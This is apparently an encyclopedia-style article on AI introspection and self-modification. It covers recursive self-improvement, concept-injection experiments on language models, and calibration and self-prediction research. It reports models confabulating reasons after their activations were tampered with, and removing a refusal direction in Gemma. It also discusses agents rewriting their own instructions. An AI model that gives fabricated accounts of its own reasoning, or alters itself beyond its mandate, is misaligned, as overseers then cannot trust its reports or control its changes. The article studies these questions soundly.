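# Introspection and self-modification in AI: effects on generalisation and recursive self-improvement

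## The claim and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, introspection means that a system reports on its own internal states or dispositions through a process that depends on those states. Repeating general knowledge about similar systems, or observing its own behaviour as an outsider would, does not count. Self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to its own memory, code, learned parameters or learning rule. Both ideas are decades old, but engineers have had systems capable enough to try them on only in the last few years. Programs built on large language models now criticise and revise their own answers, train on data they have generated, and rewrite parts of the software that runs them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on such methods from 2024 to 2026. About three quarters of them date from 2026, though the search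 favoured recent work.

Some researchers hold that a system able to inspect and change its own reasoning will find gaps in its knowledge, seek out what it needs to learn, apply those lessons in new domains, and eventually improve itself beyond what its designers built. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that sustained, general self-improvement requires an agent to evaluate and adapt its own learning process. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) calls introspection a "candidate necessary condition" for complete, autonomous recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement is improvement that also raises a system's ability to make further improvements.

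Both papers argue that self-improvement stalls without self-knowledge. The full claim is that self-knowledge is also sufficient, which neither paper proves. Zhang and colleagues write only that crossing their threshold "may" make sustained self-improvement possible, and Liu and van der Schaar concede that even their comparison of self-directed with externally directed learners needs systematic study.

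### Six premises

The claim runs together several propositions that could be true or false separately:

1. A system can observe its own reasoning and abilities accurately.
2. These observations show it where its knowledge or skill fails.
3. It directs its learning to those places.
4. It can change its own methods accordingly.
5. The changes help in domains other than the one that prompted them.
6. The changes also improve the process of making changes, so that gains compound.

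Suppose an agent keeps failing a certain kind of geometry problem. In one, A, B and C are different points on a circle with centre O, the angle AOB is 100 degrees, and the agent must find the possible values of the angle ACB. It answers 50 degrees, which is correct if C lies on the longer arc between A and B, but it never considers the shorter arc, where the angle is 130 degrees. When the agent reviews its failed attempts, it finds that it usually drew one figure and did not ask whether the points could be arranged differently (premise 1). It concludes that it knows the theorems but skips case checks (2). It sets itself practice problems that have several configurations (3) and adds a standing instruction to list the possible configurations before calculating anything (4). The same step later helps with programming, where the agent now tries a sorting routine on an empty list as well as a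 full one (5). Finally, it applies the step to its own reviews. It used to stop at the first explanation of a failure, but now it lists several and tests them, so it finds its next weakness after fewer failures (6).

Any one of these steps can fail while the others succeed. The agent might blame skipped cases when it had actually misread the diagrams, and then practise the wrong thing. It might find the weakness but have nothing to learn from. The new instruction might raise its geometry scores but slow down everything else. Even an instruction that helps everywhere might leave the agent no better at finding the next one, so that one gain doesn't lead to more.

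The whole chain is less likely to be true than any one premise in it. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming all the earlier ones were true, would give the whole chain about 26%. The chance that AI systems will improve themselves could be higher, because self-improvement may not require every premise. For example, a program could make random edits to its own instructions, keep those that raised its test score, and get better without observing its reasoning. For each premise, it therefore matters both whether it is true and whether self-improvement depends on it.

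### Where the idea came from

The oldest of the usual sources, the mathematician Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), bases its argument on design skill rather than self-observation. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. When Good mentions a machine changing itself, the machine does this by "acquiring new equipment". The understanding the essay calls for is the human designers' understanding of brains and thought.

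A year later, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, added self-knowledge. In a 1966 article that *Scientific American* excerpted fifty years later in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, he wrote that a program could not improve itself much without "a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process". It would also have to be able to tell when a change had made it better. Later retellings tend to omit the second condition, and the six premises leave it implicit, but it matters because a change of method is an improvement only by some measure. Chen and colleagues define a system as improving itself when it helps to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where an evaluator (a test suite, a proof checker, a human rater) determines what "better" means. The geometry agent's evaluator is an answer key that somebody else wrote.

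John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, worked on the first half of the chain. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), he treated self-consciousness as a program having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. His purpose was practical, since a robot doing errands in the ordinary world will often have to conclude that its memory cannot settle a question and then look for the answer elsewhere. Its companion paper, *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), lists what the robot should be able to observe: its goals and intentions, how it came by its beliefs, a journal of past events, and whether it knows a given person's telephone number.

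The telephone number is the hard item. McCarthy's robot stores its beliefs as sentences in a formal logic. To establish that it does *not* know the number, it must show that no statement of the number follows from those sentences. But everything follows from an inconsistent set of beliefs, so showing that even one sentence does not follow amounts to showing that the whole set is consistent, and Kurt Gödel had proved that a sufficiently rich theory cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy therefore had the robot conclude only that *if* its beliefs are consistent, the number does not follow from them. Working out what it did not know was thus already a technical problem for a system whose every belief was legible. In a later version of the abstract, which he revised until 2002, McCarthy still wrote that programs with much introspective consciousness "do not yet exist".

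Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, combined introspection and self-modification in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, written in 2002 and published in 2007. The paper introduces the "seed AI", an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky observes that humans can think about their thoughts but not about individual neurons, and cannot watch themselves forming a memory or allocating attention. A machine could have better access to its own workings. At the most advanced stage of self-understanding he describes, the AI connects an abstract theory of intelligence with an introspective grasp of its own cognition and with its source code and stored data. It can then invent a new cognitive process and add it to the ones it has.

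Yudkowsky also distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture is an example of the weak kind. Its growth has accelerated because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, but the brains doing the work have stayed about the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains also improve the intelligence that produces them. The paper is more cautious than its reputation suggests. In it, Yudkowsky expected a young AI to manage only small parts of itself, using simple measures that programmers supply, and described recursive self-improvement as a consequence of having built a seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI". In July 2006, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that many of the opinions behind the paper had changed.

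### Models, agents and levels

Present-day systems differ from the ones these writers imagined. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It can produce an essay, a program or a worked solution by doing this repeatedly. Its weights are the numbers that store what it has learned. A large model has many billions of them, and they normally stay fixed while people use it. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Weights resemble a person's acquired skills, and activations resemble what is going on in the person's head at a given moment, but only loosely.

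Further training changes the weights. In fine-tuning, engineers continue training the model on chosen examples, such as correct geometry solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to a variant of reinforcement learning in which the score comes from an automatic check of the answer.

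The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, consists of the prompts, tools, memory and ordinary code that turn a model into an agent. A model becomes an agent only when it runs in a loop, acting, observing the result and acting again. The geometry agent changed its standing instructions, which are part of its scaffold, but not its weights. Researchers call a model frozen when its weights stay the same in this way.

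Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, and the answer varies. The geometry agent has improved itself if "self" means the network and scaffold together, but not if it means the network alone. When a company uses its current model to help build the next one, the improved model is a different network, so the "self" would have to be something like the company's whole research operation.

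Solving a geometry problem is object-level work, while deciding what to practise or rewriting the procedure for solving such problems is meta-level work. Some self-modifying systems divide these between a task agent, which solves the problems, and a meta agent, which rewrites the system. Psychologists call the human version metacognition, which means monitoring and steering one's own thinking or learning. Liu and van der Schaar call metacognition intrinsic when the agent itself makes the decisions that shape its learning, and extrinsic when a fixed, human-designed procedure makes them. One of their examples is STaR, a 2022 method in which a model attempts problems, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats. People designed the whole loop in advance, so its metacognition is almost entirely extrinsic. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, is a mixed case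 because it tracks its own skills and picks its next task, but its method for acquiring skills never changes.

Transfer means better performance in a domain that played no part in producing the improvement. The agent's success with the sorting routine counts as transfer only if the review that led to the case-checking step included no programming tasks. If the agent had tried several wordings of the step on both geometry and programming tasks and kept the best, the gain in programming would be ordinary learning.

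"Recursive self-improvement" has a wider and a narrower definition. A November 2026 survey, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, applies the term to agents that improve both their task-solving and the mechanisms that drive further gains. Chen and colleagues reserve the open-ended kind for systems that also change the criteria of improvement, with no fixed external anchor, and call everything else bounded self-refinement. Nearly all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind. The geometry agent meets the wider definition once it starts reviewing its failures better, but it doesn't meet the narrower one because the answer key never changes.

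### Three things that inspection can mean

McCarthy's logical robot could examine its beliefs by looking them up, since each was a sentence in its memory. A language-model agent has no single place to look, so "inspecting its own reasoning" may mean reading its source code, the text it has written, or its activations. Success at one of these is poor evidence of success at another.

Source code is the easiest to reach. The scaffold is mostly plain text, and as Chen and colleagues note, the agent can inspect and edit it just as an engineer can. This is also possible in theory. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the mathematics of computation, implies that for any computable way of processing a program's text, some program processes its *own* text in that way. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that contains a description of itself and simulates its own operation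 before changing anything. But the code contains little information about a neural network. The geometry agent can learn from its scaffold which prompt comes first and when the loop stops, but not why the model tends to skip cases. That depends on the weights, which are unlabelled numbers. Zhang and colleagues say that an adequate self-description of a bare language model would have to cover the parameters and the machinery that runs them, though it need not copy every weight. They find no evidence that current models have such access, and call what the models do have "quasi-introspection".

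The geometry agent used written reasoning and logs. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, and a scaffold can store these along with tool calls, errors and scores. Reading them back is often useful, but a person or a second model could read the same log and reach the same diagnosis, so the agent has no special authority about itself here. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives an example from earlier work by Song and colleagues. It involves temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks among likely next words. When researchers asked a model to write a "crazy" sentence and then report its temperature, it generally reported a high one, across the whole range of settings they tried. A different model that saw only the prompt and the sentence could infer the temperature just as well, so what looked like introspection was the model drawing a conclusion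 from the text.

Reading activations is the demanding sense of "introspection", and the one that fits the word. Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), sets four conditions. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate. It must depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. The influence must stay inside the network and not pass through text the model has already produced. And the model must represent the fact *that* it is in the state. Being about to produce the word "love", for example, is different from registering that the word is about to come. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) draws on research into human metacognition and sets two conditions that largely overlap with Lindsey's. It requires privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states beyond what the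 input alone provides, and second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from representations about other representations.

The geometry agent met none of these conditions and did not need to, because its mistake was visible in its written work. Other mistakes are not visible there. If the network settles on one figure while processing the question, before it writes anything, the log will show a tidy solution to half the problem but not how the other half was lost. To catch that mistake by introspection, the agent would have to read its own activations.

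## Whether a language model can observe its own internal states

Simply asking the geometry agent to look for its mistake in its own activations would prove little. Language models train on text full of people describing their thoughts, so a model can give a fluent account of its own thinking whether or not it matches anything the network computed.

### What introspection excludes

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* requires that a model's report about its internal state be accurate, that it causally depend on that state, that this causal route stay inside the network, and that the model internally represent being in that state. These conditions exclude reports that only imitate introspection.

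Confabulation, in which a model invents an account that sounds like a report, usually fails on accuracy. For example, models can misdescribe the method they use for a calculation. An invented account can be right by luck, but it still fails on causal dependence because it would have been the same if the internal state had been different. General knowledge about AI fails for the same reason. A model that says it is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is correct, but it learned this in training and doesn't need to inspect anything to say it. Inference from the model's own text, as in the temperature experiment, can be accurate but fails because an outsider could draw the same conclusion.

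*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, defines introspection as a process that gives more reliable information about internal states than a third party could get using the same amount of computation or less.

Some well-known tests don't establish that a model can observe its own internal states. In one, researchers computed labels from a model's activations, showed the model sentences with their labels, and had it predict the labels of new sentences. Success seemed to be evidence of self-observation. But in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel trained simple classifiers on only the input words, before the network had processed them, and these did as well as the model or better. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell close to that of always guessing the more common label.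 The model had probably been classifying the sentences by their content rather than observing its activations.

### Concept injection

A better test needs an internal state that the researcher knows about but the input does not reveal. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, planted such a state in a model.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Concept injection changes those numbers in four steps:

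1. The researcher obtains a concept vector. For "bread", this means recording the residual stream at one layer just before the model answers a request to talk about bread, then subtracting the average recording for many other words. What is left roughly represents bread.
2. The researcher adds the vector to the same layer during an unrelated conversation. If *h* is the residual stream, *v* the vector and α the chosen strength, the new value is *h* + α*v*. Lindsey started the addition just before the question and kept it up throughout the reply.
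3. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. A second model grades the reply. A hit must be coherent, claim detection, name the right concept, and claim detection *before* naming it. A false alarm is a claim of detection when the researcher has added nothing.

The rule about order matters because the vector also makes the model more likely to write the word "bread". After writing it, the model could infer from the word that something had happened.

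Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest models Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20% of injection trials, while the public versions of the models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. The 20% is a best case, measured at one layer about two thirds of the way through the network and at an injection strength chosen because it worked. The models tended not to report weaker injections. Under stronger ones, they lost track of the task and wrote about the injected concept, or wrote gibberish. Sometimes a model denied detecting anything even though the concept clearly affected its answer, as when it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

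Even a correct answer shows only that the model detected the injection and named the concept. Opus 4.1 often also described how the thought felt, but the experiment did not test whether those descriptions were accurate. The ability also depended on the prompt. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no explanation of injection, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

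### Prior intentions and deliberate control

Nobody inserts vectors into a model during ordinary use, so Lindsey also looked for a situation in which introspection would be useful. Users can sometimes write part of a model's reply, which is called prefilling. Lindsey gave Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread" as the answer. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Normally, the model said the word was an accident.

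Lindsey then repeated the exercise while injecting the bread vector into the activations for the sentence, ahead of the prefilled answer. The model accepted the word as its own more often, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. A different word's vector had less effect, and injecting the bread vector after the answer did not have this effect. So whether the model accepted the word depended partly on its earlier activations, as well as on how well the word fitted the sentence. Injection had the most effect a little over halfway through the network, whereas the best layer for detecting injected thoughts was about two thirds of the way through, which suggests that the two rely on separate mechanisms.

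Another experiment tested whether models could control their internal states. The prompt told the model to copy out a sentence while thinking about, say, aquariums, or while not thinking about them, and Lindsey measured how closely the activations matched the aquarium vector. Every model showed a stronger match when told to think about the word. Most showed some match even when told not to, much like people told not to think of something. Offering a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as an instruction to do so. In Opus 4.1 the match had faded by the final layer, so it did not merely reflect the model preparing to write the word.

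The model has some control over its internal states here, but Lindsey notes that this control may not require introspection. The researcher used an instrument to check whether the model had succeeded, whereas a system trying to change its own reasoning in this way would have to check for itself.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open-weight models. At the best layer, Qwen claimed detection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither raised a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But they named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

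When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model had partial access to the content of the injected state, its mistakes should be close in meaning to the injected concept, such as "flour" or "bakery" for "bread". Instead, it defaulted to common, concrete, pleasant words regardless of what the researchers had injected.

Two further results support the same conclusion. When Lederman and Mahowald added the vector only until the end of the question, Qwen claimed detection about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less at the later layers. When they kept adding the vector during the reply, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words in, while right ones could take more than 40. They think the model registers a disturbance early without registering its content, and later names the concept correctly mostly because the vector is still pushing it towards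 that word.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a fixed opening exchange, then switched the injection off before asking the model about it. A model stores intermediate results for each token it reads and reuses them when processing later tokens, so any trace of the injection had to come from these stored results.

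By default, an injection barely changed the probability that the model answered "yes", which was 0.2% without one and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer carries information forward and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. If the document had just made the model more willing to claim introspection, the probability without an injection would have risen sharply too.

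Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. The vector was off by then, and a leftover push towards the word "death" could not produce the digit 4. Under the most favourable prompt, the probabilities near the end of the network identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". This appears to contradict the finding that detection is insensitive to content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist in the network without the model recognising them as effects of an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their evidence does not rule this out. In fact, with the prompt that best revealed *which* concept was present, the model did no better than chance at reporting *whether* there had been an injection.

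It is unclear how far the results generalise. A vague question about whether some concept seemed salient worked better than an accurate description of the procedure, and it worked best of all when the added document was meaningless filler. On Llama-3.3-70B, the otherwise helpful document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected by chance.

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* (2026), a post by an independent researcher, applied Lindsey's strict scoring to 400 injection trials and recorded no hits. At low strengths the replies were coherent but did not mention the concept, and at high strengths they broke down into repetition such as "caps caps caps". Lederman and Mahowald got positive results from the same model, so the post's suggestion that the ability is specific to Anthropic's way of training seems too strong. The post tested two concepts on a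 compressed copy of the weights, while Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts, counted only coherent replies and used a grader that they describe as sometimes too generous. Differences in scoring probably explain some of the disagreement.

### The circuit behind detection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for an organised mechanism behind detection, mainly in Google's open model Gemma3-27B. There would be no reason to expect such a mechanism if detection were an accident of injection. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check of the original result, though others can repeat the work on the open weights.

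The paper describes a two-stage circuit. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of features (patterns of activity that researchers can measure separately) respond more strongly as the injection gets stronger. The paper calls these features evidence carriers, and each responds to its own kinds of disturbance. Later layers contain "gate" features, which are most active when nothing unusual is happening and promote the answer "no". The evidence carriers suppress the gates, and with enough suppression the model no longer defaults to "no" and can report an injection.

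The team tested this by resetting the most important gates to the values they would have had without an injection, which reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed values into a run with no injection, the model claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. Naming the concept relied on largely different mechanisms in later layers, which fits the gap between detecting and naming that Lederman and Mahowald found.

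The circuit develops late in training. A base model has only learned to predict text, and developers then train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and often on pairs of answers, one better and one worse (preference training). The Gemma base model reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a copy from each stage, could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one after supervised fine-tuning, but could after preference training. This ability seems to depend on the contrast between answers, because training on the better answers alone failed, as did shuffling which answer in each pair was marked as better. Training on any single subject area worked to some extent. The developers did not intend to teach these models to detect injections, and Macar and colleagues do not know why preference training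 does so.

Training also holds the ability back. Chat models learn to deny having thoughts as well as to refuse harmful requests. When the team removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector to encourage accurate reports and added it to every run. This raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, with no false alarms. Since one fixed vector is unlikely to create a new ability, most of the ability was presumably already there but seldom affected the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Qwen when they read off its provisional answer at each layer. Signs of "yes" were strong near layer 60 of 64, then faded sharply before the output.

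### Whether injection merely produces a "yes"

Adding a large vector to a network disturbs all the computation that follows. This might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, or it might add randomness that makes a confident "no" less certain. Either way, some answers to the detection question would change from "no" to "yes", and the vector would then lead the model to name the concept.

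Lindsey anticipated the objection that injecting vectors simply makes the model more likely to say "yes", and tested it by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no". Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often. Sridharan, in *Introspection or entropy?* (2026), objects that counting answers can miss a shift towards "yes". A model scores both answers, and the "yes" score minus the "no" score determines the probability of "yes". If that gap moves from −10 to −6 on a question about a flat Earth, the chance of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, too small a change to notice in a few hundred answers. On a question where the gap starts at −2, the same four-point shift raises the chance from 12% to 88%.

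So Sridharan compared the gaps themselves in 14 open models. On average, injection affected responses to the detection question no more than responses to plain factual questions, with a difference of 0.013, well within the margin of error. But this average combines large, statistically clear differences in both directions, from +4.14 in one small Qwen model to −2.79 in an OLMo model, so it is weak evidence that *no* model detects anything. A second test provides stronger evidence. Sridharan asked about one concept while injecting another, such as oceans and "masquerades" respectively. No model said "yes" significantly more readily when the concepts matched.

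The randomness version differs in predicting that confident "yes" answers should weaken too. When Sridharan asked questions such as whether the Earth is round, several models shifted towards "no", but others did not. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) finds that in the small model Llama-3.1-8B, a general shift towards "yes" accounts for the whole effect.

For larger models the objection explains less. Macar and colleagues reasoned that if detection came from a single "yes" direction in the network, a vector and its exact opposite could not both trigger it. For pairs drawn from the concepts that Gemma detected well, both did in 23.3% of cases. This is evidence against a simple push towards "yes", but not against randomness, since a vector and its opposite could be equally disruptive. Lederman and Mahowald provide better evidence on randomness. A general loss of confidence would raise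 the odds of "yes" both on the detection question and on ordinary questions whose answer is "no". In the middle layers of their two models, injection raised the odds on the detection question, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but substantially *lowered* them on the ordinary questions.

The result of the document experiment also holds up under Sridharan's arithmetic. When the averages are converted into gaps, the injection moved Qwen by about 0.4 without the document and about 4.4 with it, so the rise to 39.9% is more than the same small shift from a better starting point. The study's control questions are less reassuring. Answers to plain factual questions barely moved, but they were measured as probabilities, which can hide a shift. Answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 percentage points, and under several prompts they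 moved more than answers to the detection question.

Lederman and Mahowald found a more specific bias. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a setting where these two rates differed, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of replies, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to have received injected thoughts itself more often than it made these other claims, and only the excess can count as evidence of detection.

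Researchers can get round the problem by avoiding yes-or-no questions. A comment on the post *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* describes a test in which the researcher injects a vector into one of five sentences and the model must say which, so a bias towards "yes" cannot help it choose. Accuracy rose with model size.

That still leaves open what the model detects. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel) added a condition that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the usual test, often called this prompt an injection. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two apart. Their reports may mean only that something is unusual. Better accuracy would not settle the question either. A one-line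 program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold could be an excellent detector without representing its own states *as* states. The circuit in Gemma is far more elaborate, but many weak signals that together suppress a default "no" could still be a detector of the same general kind. The evidence supports the claim that some models respond to changes inside their own networks in ways that a shift towards "yes" does not fully explain. It does not show that they meet Lindsey's requirement of a metacognitive representation, as Lindsey's paper acknowledges.

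### From an alarm to a diagnosis

A system trying to repair its own reasoning could benefit from a signal that its processing had been unusual, even if the signal didn't identify the problem. The geometry agent, for example, could use it to decide when to retry a problem or set it aside for review. But concept injection tests for a kind of anomaly that ordinary mistakes may not produce. The bread vector stands out because nothing in the conversation called for bread. When the network settles on a single figure, it does what it has done in thousands of similar problems, and the resulting activations are normal for that context, so even an anomaly detector that worked perfectly could fail to flag the mistake.

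Even if the alarm did go off, the agent would still need to know what was wrong, and the models in these experiments are worst at identifying content. An injected concept is also much simpler to identify than a faulty inference. "Bread" is one direction in the activations, present at full strength at a place the researcher chose. A skipped case is something missing from the reasoning, so to find it the agent would have to represent the steps it took, the step it should have taken, and how they relate. Lindsey leaves open whether models could detect even an injected statement, as opposed to a single word.

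The prefilling experiment comes closest to a model checking its own work, because the model compares an output with what it had been about to produce. That could catch a slip, such as writing 130 when the network had been about to produce 50. It would not help when the planned answer was itself wrong, as the geometry agent's answer of 50 was. In the same experiment, after the researcher tampered with the model's activations, the model gave a reason for the word that was unrelated to the real cause. An agent that rewrote its instructions based on such an explanation would be correcting a fault it did not have.

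## Whether a system knows what it can and cannot do

A system may know much about its abilities without reading its own activations. Calibration concerns single answers. The geometry agent is well calibrated if about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. Gap knowledge concerns subjects and skills. The agent would have some if it knew that it does badly on problems with several possible figures. Self-prediction concerns behaviour, such as whether the agent would give up a correct answer if a user objected.

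Premise 2 is about a system's knowledge of its own gaps, but most experiments measure calibration or self-prediction. These abilities can still help, since an agent that knows which of its answers are doubtful can look for a pattern among them. But as with reports about internal states, general knowledge may be enough for accurate calibration and self-prediction. Someone who says "I put off unpleasant jobs" would probably also be right if they said the same of a stranger.

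### Calibration

Suppose the geometry agent answers 100 problems. It assigns 50 of its answers a 90% chance of being right, and 40 of them (80%) are right. It assigns the other 50 a 60% chance, and 30 of them (60%) are right. The agent is overconfident by 10 points on the first group and exactly right on the second. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group, which here is 5 points.

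Confidence can have a low error and still not be useful. An agent that said 70% every time and got 70 of the 100 right would have an error of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone find the 30 mistakes. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The agent that always says 70% scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The overconfident agent scores about 0.62, so its confidence is the better guide to what needs practice.

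Early language models were poorly calibrated. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested three of them on question answering and found that the probabilities the models gave their answers did not match how often they were right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported much better results for Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with size. But replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

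For open questions, the researchers had the model write an answer and then state the probability that it was true. The model judged its answer better when it first saw several other answers of its own to the same question. The researchers also trained models to estimate the probability "that I know" the answer, or P(IK), before answering. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, and if 20 were right, the model learned to predict a probability of about two thirds.

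On new trivia questions, P(IK) had a discrimination score of 0.86. A model trained only on trivia scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but 0.69 on writing short programs and 0.62 on mathematical word problems. It was often poorly calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task, mostly because it was underconfident. P(IK) did respond sensibly to new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article with the answer.

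A model could achieve all this by learning which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of the same size and design that had trained on different text. On trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.48 and A's was 0.41. Each model therefore had some information about itself in particular, but the difference between the models averaged only about 0.06.

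### Recognising an unfamiliar name

Researchers have found a mechanism that provides some of this model-specific information. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked small Gemma models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched the activations for features that were active on one group but not the other.

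Some features worked across all four kinds of name. A "known" feature was active on "LeBron James", and an "unknown" feature was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown". Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma model decline to answer almost every question, including one about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The "unknown" feature also weakened the parts of the network that normally fetch facts about a name.

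Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has a similar circuit. Features that promote a "can't answer" reply are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them, much as signs of an injection suppress Gemma's default "no". The circuit can misfire. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to weaken the default refusal, even though the model lacked the information to answer correctly.

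The mistake shows why this ability need not involve introspection. The circuit detects whether a name is familiar, which usually indicates that the model knows facts about it, but does not check whether the model has found the requested fact. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites the circuit as an example of how a model can answer questions about its own knowledge without introspecting on its activations. Ferrando and colleagues warn that such a mechanism need not imply any other form of self-knowledge.

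An agent could still use it to find gaps in its knowledge, for instance by listing the names it doesn't recognise and looking them up. It wouldn't help with the circle problem, where every term is familiar and the agent knows all the theorems it needs.

### Predicting its own answers

An experimenter can separate self-knowledge from general knowledge by testing whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence does. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this test with questions about a model's hypothetical answers, such as what the second letter of its reply would be if it had to continue a given sentence, or whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even.

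The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same thousands of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples raised its accuracy only to about 35%. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%.

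In a further test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although the training included no questions about how it would now behave. They suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally how its answer would begin and then reading off the second letter.

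That would also explain the failures. The models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, and a review is too long to work out in one internal step. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time, compared with 74.5% for Llama itself.

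*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model predicts it only because the two had different training data or learn differently. A model is also more similar to itself than to any other model, so it has an advantage even if it only guesses what a similar system would do. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the middle position that a model has special access to the abstractions it has learned, but can use them to predict itself without being aware of its own processing.

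Whichever reading is right, this kind of self-prediction has little practical use, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who wants to know how a model would answer a question can just ask it. To find its weaknesses, a system needs to know how it tends to perform across many questions.

### Descriptions that fit any model

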